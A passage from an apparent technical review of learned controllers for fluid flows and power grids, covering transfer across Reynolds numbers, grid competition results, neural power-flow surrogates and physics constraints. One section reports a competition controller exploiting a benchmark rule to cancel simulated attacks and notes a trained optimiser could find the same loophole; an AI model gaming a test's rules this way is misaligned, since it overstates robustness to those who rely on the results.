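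The 11% figure for total drag is more useful to an aircraft designer because it also accounts for pressure drag and friction on the uncontrolled parts of the wing. The change in Reynolds number, from 206 in the channel to 200,000 on the wing, is easy to overstate because the two values are defined differently. The channel's value uses the friction speed $u_\tau$ and the channel's height, while the wing's uses the flight speed and the wing's length from front to back, so their ratio is a poor measure of how much the turbulence near the two walls differed.

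The main benefit is that exploring control strategies in the channel takes much less computation than on the wing, which Lagemann and colleagues estimate at more than 10,000 times less. Even with regular checks on the full wing, the total time falls by a factor of about 60.

Other transfers in *HydroGym* gave less consistent results. Lagemann and colleagues moved cylinder policies from a Reynolds number of 200 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 3,900, from round cylinders to square ones, and from two dimensions to three. Without retraining, the immediate benefit was limited in some cases. Further training on the new flow worked consistently and took about half as many episodes as starting from scratch. This saves a lot of computing, but an operator who needed the controller to work on first use could not rely on these transfers.

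### When the actuators lose their effect

A policy can target the right mechanism and still fail because its actuators have lost control authority, the ability to affect the flow. *Toward fully stabilized flow control using deep reinforcement learning* compared five jet positions on a simulated cylinder. At a Reynolds number of 100, policies suppressed the lift fluctuations from every position. At 400, policies trained with the basic method did so only from 90° and 105°, which are both near where the flow separates.

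*Optimizing synthetic jet placement for control stability in increasing reynolds number flows* (Jia and Xu, 2026) extended the comparison to higher Reynolds numbers. The table shows two of its five jet positions. An angle of 90° is the top of the cylinder, and 120° is on its upstream side. Lift fluctuation is the standard deviation of the lift coefficient.

| Reynolds number | Jet position | Drag reduction | Lift fluctuation |
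|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90° | 37.4% | 0.148 |
| 500 | 120° | 36.5% | 0.262 |
| 1,000 | 90° | 49.1% | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 120° | 44.2% | 0.748 |

At a Reynolds number of 1,000, moving the jets lowers the drag reduction by about five percentage points but makes the lift fluctuation 12 times larger, though still well below the uncontrolled flow's 2.70. Average drag is therefore a poor indicator of lost control authority.

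Jia and Xu trained a separate policy for each case, so their results don't measure transfer, but they suggest that some losses at a new speed would remain even after retraining. The jets don't account for all of the loss, since *Toward fully stabilized flow control using deep reinforcement learning* recovered much of the performance at Reynolds numbers up to 400 with a redesigned reward and added measurements.

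### Does one explanation fit?

A natural explanation for these results is that transfer works when the same instability or flow structure dominates in the new conditions and the actuators can still affect it. Guastoni and colleagues similarly write that the physical features a policy exploits must also be present in the new flow. They warn that a policy may do worse at a higher Reynolds number because other mechanisms may cause the drag.

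| Transfer | Same mechanism? | Actuators still effective? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff body, 15 and 17 m/s to 6–36 m/s (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Less drag across the range |
| Intake, 5 million to 10 and 15 million (Mondal and Jagtap) | Probably | Yes | No unstart, but strong oscillations |
| Narrow to larger channel (Guastoni and colleagues) | Mostly | Yes | Drag reduction falls from 43% to 30% |
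| Channel to wing (Lagemann and colleagues) | Yes, near the wall | Yes | 11% less total drag |
| Cylinder, 1,000 to 2,000 (Varela and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | 19% less drag, worse lift |
| Cylinder, 100 to 2,000 (Varela and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, with another policy | No drag reduction |

The explanation fits most of the table, but the last two rows are hard to reconcile with it. The policies trained at 100 and 1,000 used the same slow strategy on the same flow with the same jets. At 2,000, regular vortex shedding still dominated the uncontrolled wake, and the policy trained at 1,000 reduced drag with slow jet movements. Yet the policy trained at 100 barely affected the pressure near the cylinder.

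A likely reason is that the policy could no longer time its commands. At a Reynolds number of 100, the wake is smooth and periodic, so a policy can learn a simple relation between the pressure readings and the right moment to blow. At 2,000, the readings are irregular, and the old relation may give the wrong moment or too weak a command. Varela and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, transfer has a third requirement: the policy must still be able to work out the right command from its measurements. Scaling the inputs helps meet this requirement.

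The explanation is also easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, because using it as a prediction requires engineers to find out what dominates the new flow before they run the controller. Zhang and colleagues showed how to do part of this. They measured the uncontrolled wake at different speeds and plotted its fluctuations against the Strouhal number instead of the raw frequency. The curves nearly coincided, which is good evidence that the same instabilities were present. Engineers could check the actuators' authority separately by moving them in a fixed pattern at the new speed and measuring the response, so neither check requires trusting the policy.

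### What the tunnels have and have not tested

Only some of this evidence comes from physical experiments. The cylinder, intake, channel and wing results are all simulated, and the cylinder comparisons at different jet positions and the intake tests used two-dimensional flow. Simulated results can also depend on small differences in the solver's accuracy. Mondal and Jagtap found that a slightly less accurate version of their solver produced false oscillations and got the timing of unstart wrong.

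*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow* (Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth, 2026) describes a second tunnel experiment, which used pulsed jets to keep air attached to a downward ramp. The policy opened and closed the jets' valves based on a single sensor that measured the direction of the flow at the wall. It learned on the real flow and found a good strategy after about two minutes of recorded data.

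The reward depended on a single sensor. With the learned policy, the air there flowed forwards about 53% of the time, roughly one percentage point more than with the best periodic pulsing. Periodic pulsing did better further upstream. Avdiiv and colleagues suspect that the learned policy sometimes left the valves closed for so long that the flow began to separate again.

Training and testing both took place at 20 m/s, so the experiment doesn't show whether the controller transfers to other speeds. But if two minutes of training is enough, an operator of a tunnel or a fixed installation could retrain at each new speed and might not need transfer. This works only where a bad command during training does no harm, so a hypersonic engine's controller could not learn about unstart this way in flight.

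Neither tunnel experiment tested a policy trained in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues consider transfer from simulation to experiment very difficult at high Reynolds numbers, because turbulence is chaotic and involves many interacting scales. The evidence for such transfer is therefore weaker in flow control than in tokamak shape control, where policies trained in a simulator have run on the machine without retraining. The gains in experiments are also smaller than most of those in simulations. One is the 3.64% on the Ahmed body, and another is a 6.7% reduction in friction drag by a learned controller, from an experiment by Fang and colleagues that Avdiiv and colleagues cite. The experimental and simulated set-ups differ too much for the gap to measure simulator error, but it would be unreasonable to expect the 49% from a two-dimensional cylinder on a real vehicle.

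### Average drag and the worst moment

Most of these studies report averages over a long run, which can hide brief failures. When Guastoni and colleagues switched on their channel policy, drag rose sharply for a short time before it fell. This would hardly matter for a ship or a pipeline. One of Mondal and Jagtap's two learning algorithms briefly let the shocks escape from the intake at two of the three blockage levels it had trained on. The pressure at one point jumped to about 60 times that of the oncoming air in one case and over 100 times in the other, before the policy recovered. An engine might not survive such a spike, even though the average airflow afterwards looked healthy.

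The number of runs limits the conclusions that can be drawn about rare failures. Five successful runs at one speed are good evidence that a controller usually works there, but a controller that failed in 45% of runs would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. Five runs may be enough for a drag-saving flap, where an occasional failure wastes a little fuel, but they would be far too few for an intake.

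Anyone claiming that a flow controller generalises should therefore state what changed, over what range, and which result stayed acceptable. It is fair to claim that Zhang and colleagues' policy reduced average drag on one body shape in steady wind of known speed between 6 and 36 m/s. A claim of generalisation across Reynolds numbers would be broader, because it would also include larger bodies with slower wakes. Results over a sixfold range of speed are not evidence that the policy can handle crosswinds, gusts or faulty pressure sensors.

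## Grid controllers under line outages, new topologies and rare events

A transmission line can drop out instantly, whereas a change in wind speed alters a flow gradually. After an outage, the same circuit laws apply with different coefficients, and a controller may have only minutes to act before other lines overheat.

Transmission grids carry power over long distances at high voltage. Their operators have to keep every line below its thermal limit, keep voltages within a safe range, and match generation to consumption (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, so operators or automatic protection disconnect it.

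Operators can relieve an overload by redispatching, which means raising one generator's output and lowering another's, or by curtailing wind and solar power. Both are expensive, but changing the grid's topology, or pattern of connections, costs almost nothing. Operators can switch a line on or off, or split a substation into two network nodes by moving some of its lines, generators and loads to a second busbar (a shared conductor). Choosing a topology is difficult because there are so many options. A single substation in a standard 118-node test grid can have 65,000 configurations, according to *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025).

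Voltage regulation is a separate task, done mostly in the distribution networks that deliver power to homes. Controllers adjust transformers, capacitors and solar inverters to keep the voltage within about 5% of its nominal value. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes that precise models of these networks are hard to obtain because their topology changes often and they have few sensors.

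### What one lost line does to the rest

Engineers call the nodes of a grid buses. At each bus, generation minus consumption has to equal the power that flows out through the lines. For active power, the part that does useful work, this means

$$p_i = |v_i| \sum_j |v_j|\,\big(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is generation minus consumption at bus $i$, $|v_i|$ is the size of the voltage there, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in voltage angle between buses $i$ and $j$. The coefficients $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which oscillates between source and load without doing useful work. Solving all these equations together is the power-flow problem. The solution then has to respect the limits

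$$\rho_\ell = \frac{|I_\ell|}{\bar I_\ell} \le 1, \qquad 0.95 \le |v_i| \le 1.05$$

where $I_\ell$ is the current on line $\ell$, $\bar I_\ell$ its thermal limit, and the voltage is a fraction of its nominal value.

An outage changes the coefficients $G$ and $B$ at both ends of the lost line, and the whole solution shifts. In a common linear approximation, the flow on line $\ell$ after the loss of line $e$ is

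$$F_\ell^{\text{after}} = F_\ell + L_{\ell e}\,F_e$$

where $L_{\ell e}$ is the share of the lost line's flow that moves to line $\ell$. Suppose identical lines join three buses, A, B and C, in a triangle, and a generator at A sends 90 MW to a town at B. The direct line carries 60 MW, and the detour through C carries 30 MW because it is twice as long. If the direct line fails, both lines of the detour carry 90 MW. With a limit of 80 MW, their loading jumps from 38% to 113%.

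The outage also changes what the controls do. Before the outage, moving 10 MW of generation from A to C adds about 3 MW to the line between C and B. Afterwards, the same move doesn't change the flow on that line, because everything B consumes has to pass through it. The effects of redispatching that a policy learned on the intact grid are therefore wrong for the damaged one.

### The competitions and their winners

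Most research on learned grid controllers uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, which started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. An episode typically covers one or four weeks of operation in five-minute steps. It ends early if, for example, a load loses its connection or the power-flow equations have no solution.

In the 2026 edition, as Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, a line trips after more than three consecutive overloaded steps, or at once if it carries over twice its limit. The score for an episode is

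$$0.8\,C_{\text{op}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lc}}$$

Both terms lie between −100 and 100. Higher operating costs, including the cost of a blackout, lower $C_{\text{op}}$, which is 0 for a controller that does nothing. $C_{\text{lc}}$ rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses.

Winning agents relied heavily on methods other than learning. Only one of the competition entries that van der Sar and colleagues review, a joint winner from 2019, chose actions without simulating them first. A typical later agent does nothing until a line approaches its limit, then simulates a shortlist of actions and takes the best. It uses simple rules to reconnect lines and restore the standard topology when the grid is calm. The 2022 winner combined a neural network with tree search, while the second- and third-placed agents used no learned policy. The 2023 winner paired a learned topology agent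 with a conventional optimiser for redispatching.

Since 2020, some editions of the competition have included an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, about once a day in 2021. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, found that some agents trained against such an opponent acted preventively. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) noted that even the best agents failed in over 30% of the competitions' test scenarios.

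### Cancelled attacks in the 2026 results

The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues was one of the five top-ranked entries in 2026. It completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines, and scored 64.39. It collects candidate actions from a library, linear formulas and an optimiser. It then simulates each one ten minutes ahead with the full equations and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, rather than using a learned decision rule.

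Learning was tried in three places. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and the best network for ranking actions only tied with the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. These results apply to the models tested, not to learned control in general.

The controller also takes advantage of a rule in the benchmark. The opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions, but it cancels an attack if any attackable line in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line open in each region when loading permits. Krame Kadurha and colleagues measured the effect in 764 local scenarios:

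| Controller | Weeks completed, of 764 | Attacks that took place |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Same, without opening lines in advance | 679 | 2,378 |
| Do nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 | 3,513 |

There were only 62 attacks, so at least 702 of the 764 weeks had none, and the full controller's 92% completion rate is weak evidence that it can withstand sudden outages. The second row is more informative because the controller faced about three attacks a week and still completed 89% of the weeks, a good result for such a harsh test. On a real grid, opening a line doesn't stop a storm from bringing down another, and it removes a spare path. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that an attacker who could choose another target might exploit the lost redundancy.

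The organisers had foreseen that agents might adapt to an opponent's particular behaviour, so *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) lists unpredictability among the principles for designing the opponent. Here, human designers found the loophole by reading the rules, but an optimiser trained against the same opponent could also find it.

Learned agents do much better on a small grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), an agent that combines a neural network with tree search survived 98.43% of the steps on a 14-bus grid, compared with 91.80% for the best agent without search and 10.5% for doing nothing. Zetto and colleagues still conclude that a reliable system needs rules specific to power grids as well as reinforcement learning.

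### Topologies that training left out

Most of these tests use new patterns of load and generation on a familiar grid. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested new topologies. They trained neural networks to imitate expert programs that search for good actions by simulation. The training data covered the intact 14-bus grid and six versions that each lacked one line, and the test grids each lacked one of two other lines.

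A fully connected network receives all measurements as one long list, while a graph network passes information along the grid's connections. The table shows the better of the two graph designs. Its last column comes from simulations in which one of the two new lines failed at random, twice a day for four hours.

| Controller | Chose the expert's action, familiar topologies | Chose the expert's action, new topologies | Days completed, new outages |
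|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on the new topologies | – | 80.7% | 92.7% |
| Do nothing | – | – | 54.2% |

The fully connected network's agreement with the expert fell by more than half, yet it completed 84% of the days. Several actions often work equally well, and on more than half of the days no action was necessary. A controller can therefore have a high completion rate on a new topology even if it has mostly failed to generalize to it. The graph network did better, which is consistent with the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024), but it still completed fewer days than the same design trained on the new topologies.

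Simulation at run time helped a great deal. De Jong and colleagues let the graph network act only when a simulation showed that its action would cause no overload, and used the more cautious expert program whenever a line exceeded its limit. This raised completion under the new outages to 95.4%, compared with 98.5% for the version trained on them. The version not trained on them therefore lost three times as many days (4.6% compared with 1.5%).

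An episode can also be too easy or too short to reveal a problem with transfer. In Malik's study of a safety filter for a grid policy, episodes were 200 steps long, which is less than 17 hours. The unfiltered policy lasted about 50 steps after a forced outage on the small training grid, but it survived all 200 on a larger, unfamiliar grid with no forced outage.

The evidence for voltage controllers is weaker. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) gave a controller extra information about the network's shape and tested it on outage scenarios. The controller supplied 4–6% more energy than a learned baseline, and its voltage violations were 6–8% lower. These gains are only relative to another learned controller, and training for both drew on the same set of outage scenarios, so they provide little evidence about performance in unfamiliar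 outages. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) warns that learned voltage controllers generalise poorly to unseen scenarios and may issue infeasible commands. Other researchers design voltage controllers to be stable from the start.

### Accurate voltages, impossible flows

Checking possible outages can require thousands of power-flow solutions every five minutes, so several groups have trained neural surrogates to replace the solver. Average voltage error is a poor way to judge them. If a surrogate predicts voltages 1% too high at two neighbouring buses, the flow between them hardly changes, but if one is 1% too high and the other 1% too low, the equations imply a large flow that doesn't exist. Rivera and colleagues therefore measure the imbalance at each bus, which is the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the power-flow equations.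 This also avoids penalising a surrogate for finding a valid solution that differs from the solver's.

Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, compared four neural surrogates on a 2,224-bus model of the British grid. The table compares the surrogate with the lowest voltage error to a trivial method that always predicts each bus's average voltage. MVA is a unit that combines active and reactive power.

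| Prediction | Voltage error (root mean square) | Mean imbalance | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bus's average voltage | 2.3% | 12 MVA | 588 MVA |
| Neural surrogate | 0.9% | 9 MVA | 1,982 MVA |
| Same surrogate, corrected | 0.6% | 5 MVA | 508 MVA |

The surrogate cut the voltage error by more than half, but its worst imbalance was over three times that of the trivial method and comparable to the output of a large power station. The other three surrogates had a higher mean imbalance than the trivial method before correction.

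The correction subtracts the surrogate's average error and removes any part of its prediction that doesn't fit the main patterns in the training solutions. This works well when new solutions resemble those, but it can discard real effects of unusual conditions. Kim and colleagues tested another corrected surrogate on grids with one or two components out of service. With one out, its voltage error rose only from 1.28% to 1.31%, but a few isolated imbalances became much worse. A change in the distribution of loads caused a broader decline.

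Moving to an unfamiliar grid is harder still. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three surrogates on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. The worst imbalance in a case was up to 45 times the mean (775 compared with 17). Training on all three small grids together worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone.

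Randomly scaling the lines' electrical properties during training, a form of domain randomisation, reduced one surrogate's mean imbalance on the large grid by 54.6%. Removing extra lines and generators at random did not help consistently. Sanghi and colleagues suggest that some of those removals may have created grids with no valid solution, in which case randomisation has to produce plausible grids as well as varied ones.

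Errors can also concentrate in one kind of constraint. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) examined surrogates that predict the cheapest way to run a grid. In one of them, the median violation was 21.1 units for the active-power balance but 0.033 for the generators' reactive-power limits. Such a surrogate could pass a check on its generators while predicting a physically impossible grid state.

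The most dangerous error for a controller is a prediction that a limit will hold when it won't. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power flow* (2026) describes a search for such cases, and other researchers compute worst-case bounds on the errors of such networks. These errors can also arise without an adversary, because choosing the switching action with the lowest predicted loading favours actions whose loading the network underestimates, just as policy optimisation favours errors in a surrogate model.

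Overload control often leaves enough time to avoid this risk. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller simulated its candidate actions with the full equations and still made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, when it had five minutes per step. A designer could use a surrogate to shorten the list of candidates and a trusted solver to check those that remain. The solver would catch bad actions that the surrogate had kept, but it would not recover good ones that the surrogate had removed.

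### Why averages hide the dangerous cases

Grids run normally almost all the time, and most of the harm comes from rare combinations of events, such as a second line failing before operators have dealt with the first. Operators therefore usually follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. This is a much stricter test of a controller than its average performance over ordinary weeks.

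Suppose a particular double outage happens once in ten years and a controller always fails when it does. The controller would still complete 99.8% of weeks. A test of 208 random weeks, the size of the 2026 final, would have about a two-in-three chance of not including the outage. Even a controller that completed all 208 weeks could still fail about once every 70 weeks, at 95% confidence. The 19 failures in the actual final amount to one every 11 weeks, though the benchmark's opponent makes outages far more frequent than normal.

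Counting survived steps hides failures even more, because an agent that fails late in an episode gets credit for every earlier step. In week-long episodes, an agent that always failed at the start of the seventh day would survive 86% of steps but complete no episodes. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) reports both measures for a 14-bus grid. The weakest design survived 94.3% of steps and completed 86.7% of episodes, while the best survived 99.3% of steps and completed 96.7% of episodes.

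Testers can force each outage and report each result separately so that the average doesn't hide rare cases. A grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single outages and 17,205 possible pairs, and each needs testing at several levels of load and wind. The opponent in the 2026 competition attacks only 22 lines, so the results provide little evidence of how a controller handles the sudden loss of any of the other 164. Estimating the overall risk also requires knowing how often outages occur together, because a storm can make several lines fail at once.

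### Advice to operators of real grids

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has introduced GridOptions, a tool that suggests topologies to its operators. The tool covers eight substations, plans a day ahead and relies on fast power-flow calculations. De Jong and colleagues, two of whom work at TenneT, report that even simple strategies from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. Its developers have proposed using machine learning to speed it up. Artelys, a consultancy that had entered an agent in the 2023 competition, describes in its *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) a decision-support tool that it was developing for TenneT, also for day-ahead topology plans.

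Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports that GENCO, a neural power-flow solver, passed validation on the topology of a real transmission grid. GENCO predicts the state of a grid and doesn't choose actions.

None of these three systems sends commands to the grid. Advising operators is a sensible first use because they can check a day-ahead suggestion with a trusted solver and reject it. But the results then depend partly on the operators' judgement, so a good record as an adviser would be only weak evidence of how the same software would perform if it switched lines itself within minutes of an outage.

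## What physics constraints guarantee and what they leave open

Several of the neural surrogates for power grids predicted voltages well but violated the power-flow equations. One remedy is to build known physics into the learned model or policy. Designers can penalise a model for violating an equation, choose an architecture that satisfies a law exactly, use known invariances to rescale or mirror the inputs, or restrict the policy to a family that is provably stable. Each gives some assurance beyond the data, though often less than the label "physics-informed" suggests.

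### Penalties for violating an equation

Suppose a network $\hat f$ predicts how fast the state changes, and engineers believe the true rate is $f$. A physics penalty adds the mismatch to the ordinary error on the data:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f(x_j) - f(x_j)\big\|^2$$

Training evaluates the penalty at $M$ chosen states $x_j$ and weights it by $\lambda$. This lowers the average mismatch over those states, but only as far as the trade-off with the data error allows. At states far from every $x_j$, nothing keeps $\hat f$ close to $f$, yet the earlier bound on a surrogate's error depends on the worst mismatch, not the average.

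*MPINeuralODE* (Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on a textbook predator-prey model, in which both populations cycle forever and a function of the two, $H$, stays constant. The table shows mean squared errors and the average relative drift in $H$.

| Model | Error, typical starts | Error, held-out starts | Drift in $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.31 | 20.46 | 108% |
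| With physics penalty | 2.68 | 16.56 | 94% |
| With more varied starting points | 2.66 | 16.10 | 94% |
| With both | 3.31 | 15.63 | 93% |
| Correct equations, four constants to fit | 0.00000013 | 0.0000032 | 0.35% |

The physics penalty cut the error on held-out starting populations by 19% but doubled it on typical ones. Training on more varied starting points and penalizing jumps between segments of a trajectory did slightly better without using the equations. With a drift of over 90%, the orbits can hardly be right unless a few very bad runs dominate the average, although Yang and colleagues write that a model can be "right about the orbits yet wrong about the rates".

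The last row is the most informative because its model drew on the same knowledge as the penalised network. According to the abstract, the method needs no knowledge of the governing equations, but the penalty compares the network with the true equations. Using them as a penalty removed a fifth of the error, while using them as a fixed form removed nearly all of it. Someone who has the complete equations doesn't need the network. Penalties are of more practical interest when only part of the physics is known, and then they constrain the network even less.

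### Laws that hold exactly

A Hamiltonian neural network satisfies a conservation law by construction. For a pendulum with angle $\theta$ and momentum $p$, the network outputs a single number, the learned energy $\hat H(\theta, p)$, and the motion follows from its derivatives:

$$\dot\theta = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial \theta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat H}{dt} = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial \theta}\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

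The model conserves $\hat H$ at every state, including states far from any data, but $\hat H$ may not be the pendulum's real energy. Suppose the real energy, in convenient units, is $H = \tfrac12 p^2 + (1-\cos\theta)$, and the network has learned $\hat H = \tfrac12 p^2 + 0.8\,(1-\cos\theta)$. The model's gravity, and therefore its restoring force, is then 20% too weak.

| Question | Model | Real pendulum |
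|---|---|---|
| Does a free swing keep its size? | Yes | Yes |
| How long does a small swing take? | 7.02 | 6.28 |
| How high does it swing from the bottom with $p = 1$? | 68° | 60° |
| Does it go over the top with $p = 1.9$? | Yes | No, it stops at 144° |
| Does a torque of 0.9 times the tilt, plus damping, balance it upright? | Yes | No, it falls over |

Only the first prediction holds. After about five small swings, the model places the pendulum on the wrong side. It also gets the highest angle wrong, which an operating limit would depend on, and a controller that passes tests on the model lets the real pendulum fall. Exact conservation therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller designed on the model will be stable or that the plant will stay within its limits.

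The toy model's energy error does stay bounded, which is valuable. Along its predicted path from $p = 1$, the real energy oscillates between 0.5 and 0.625. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained a Hamiltonian network and a plain one on the same data, with nearly the same number of parameters and the same numerical integrator, then ran both for ten times the length of the training trajectories. The plain network's energy error kept growing, whereas the Hamiltonian network's levelled off early and ended 42 times smaller. The Hamiltonian network's mean squared trajectory error was also 15.8 times smaller.

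The advantage depended on having enough data. With only eight training trajectories, the Hamiltonian network's error in predicting rates of change was twice the plain network's. In one run, Kemunto and colleagues switched to an integrator designed to preserve energy, but the drift rose by a factor of 2.7. That integrator requires the energy to split into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on momentum, and the learned $\hat H$ may not split this way.

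For a body orbiting another under gravity, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was one-eighth of the plain network's, but still reached roughly a tenth of a typical orbit's energy within two orbits. In both experiments, the test trajectories started from the same range of states as the training trajectories, so the results show that the constraint helps over longer runs but leave open whether it helps in new conditions.

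*PHDME* (2026) comes closer to an out-of-distribution test. An unconstrained network reproduced the waves it was trained on but failed when started from a new state with a different energy, while a model with Hamiltonian structure transferred to the new state. The second model was also a diffusion model, which is a quite different kind of network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Hamiltonian structure.

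### Correcting the output, and constraints that did not help

Plasmas, flows and grids all gain and lose energy, yet a basic Hamiltonian network cannot represent friction. Imposing such a structure on the wrong system can do harm. *Lagrangian neural ODEs* (2025) reports a significantly worse fit after imposing a Lagrangian, another energy-like function that generates the motion, on a system that has none.

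Projection is more flexible. The network makes any prediction $\tilde x$, and a solver replaces it with the nearest state that satisfies the law $g(x) = 0$:

$$x = \arg\min_{x'} \tfrac12\|x' - \tilde x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } g(x') = 0$$

If a model divides a tank into four cells and its prediction falls 2 kg short of the total mass fixed by the conservation law, projection adds 0.5 kg to each cell. The total is then exact, but the distribution is still wrong if the missing mass belonged in one cell. *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators* (2025) relates a similar correction to a penalty of infinite weight, but the correction avoids the unstable training that very large penalties cause. Gao (2025), in *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws*, reports that exact corrections also made predictions more accurate on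 several equations, including the shallow-water equations.

*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2025) compares models that use a penalty, a projection or neither to enforce physical constraints. The models contain the known part of the equations and use a network for the remainder, much like the ramp-down model from TCV. For a rotating rigid body, the average error was 0.024 with no constraint, 0.090 with a penalty and 0.019 with projection. The penalty also barely reduced constraint violations. The comparison may understate how well penalties can work, because Spotorno and colleagues used the same fixed settings for every model, and Yang and colleagues found that the penalty's weight alone could change the validation error by up to 42%.

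Projection did not perform best on every system. On a simple mass and spring, an ordinary network with a penalty generalised better, and the projected model's error rose with more training data. Some versions of projection also failed numerically on two of the six test systems. On a robot arm, the projected model trained on a tenth of the data beat the penalised network trained on all of it by a factor of thousands, but the equations built into the projected model were already complete, so its network had nothing left to learn. Spotorno and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how much the known physics simplifies what remains to be learned. They also warn that projecting onto a wrong law can be worse than integrating slightly wrong equations.

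Some reported gains from physics constraints may not come from the physics. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that enforcing a conserved quantity improved the predictions of all three models of a conservative system. It also tested random constraints of matching size, a control that few such studies include, and found that the improvement was specific to the right constraint in only two of the models.

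Most of these systems have a handful of variables. For flows with shock waves, Jagtap considers physics-aware and hybrid methods largely untested.

### Scaling and symmetry

An invariance means that two situations are physically the same apart from their units, position or orientation. For units, any physical law can be rewritten in dimensionless ratios by Buckingham's theorem, so two plants with equal ratios behave identically once the scales are converted.

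Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, used this to move finished policies between machines. If $\pi$ returns the torque for a pendulum of mass $m_0$ and length $l_0$, the torque for another pendulum under the same gravity $g$ is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{m_1 l_1}{m_0 l_0}\;\pi\!\left(\theta,\ \dot\theta\sqrt{l_1/l_0}\right)$$

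The conversion is exact if both pendulums have the same ratio of maximum torque to weight times length, $\tau_{\max}/(mgl)$, and the episode length and reward weights also match after scaling. Pascoa and colleagues trained a policy in simulation for a 1.07 kg pendulum and ran it on real ones. For two of these, at 0.74 kg and 1.73 kg, they chose torque limits that kept the ratio at about 0.41, and the scaled policy lost no performance.

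If the arm's length doubles but the motor stays the same, the ratio falls to about 0.21, and the scaled policy may command 3.2 newton metres of torque from a motor that can deliver only 1.6. Scaled policies still did better than unscaled ones on pendulums that were not equivalent, but the theorem does not guarantee this. On a simulated running robot, Pascoa and colleagues scaled by mass, leg length and gravity, so the scaling did not correct for changes in body length.

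Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith go further in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025), training both the surrogate and the policy on dimensionless quantities. Their controller must be given the values of the plant properties that change, such as a mass or a length, just as the bluff-body controller had to be given the wind speed.

Symmetry has the same limit. In the convection problem, shifting a simulated flow sideways by the width of a heater, or mirroring it, gives another valid flow. Plotzki and Peitz used this to turn each simulated episode into 24. But this could not supply the two-cell flows missing from the random-heating records, because shifting or mirroring a four-cell flow does not change its number of cells.

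### Equations with few terms

Another way to constrain a surrogate is to require a short formula. In sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), engineers choose a library $\Theta$ of candidate terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xu$, and the algorithm looks for coefficients $\Xi$, most of them zero, that fit the data:

$$x_{k+1} = \Theta(x_k, u_k)\,\Xi, \qquad \Xi = \arg\min_{\Xi'} \|Y - \Theta\,\Xi'\|^2 + R(\Xi')$$

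Here $Y$ holds the recorded next states, and $R$ penalises formulas with many terms. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) trained policies inside ensembles of such models and refitted the models as new data came in. On a standard task, swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method needed about 100 times fewer interactions with the full simulator than ordinary reinforcement learning. Neural surrogates did much worse under the same scheme, probably because they had too little data.

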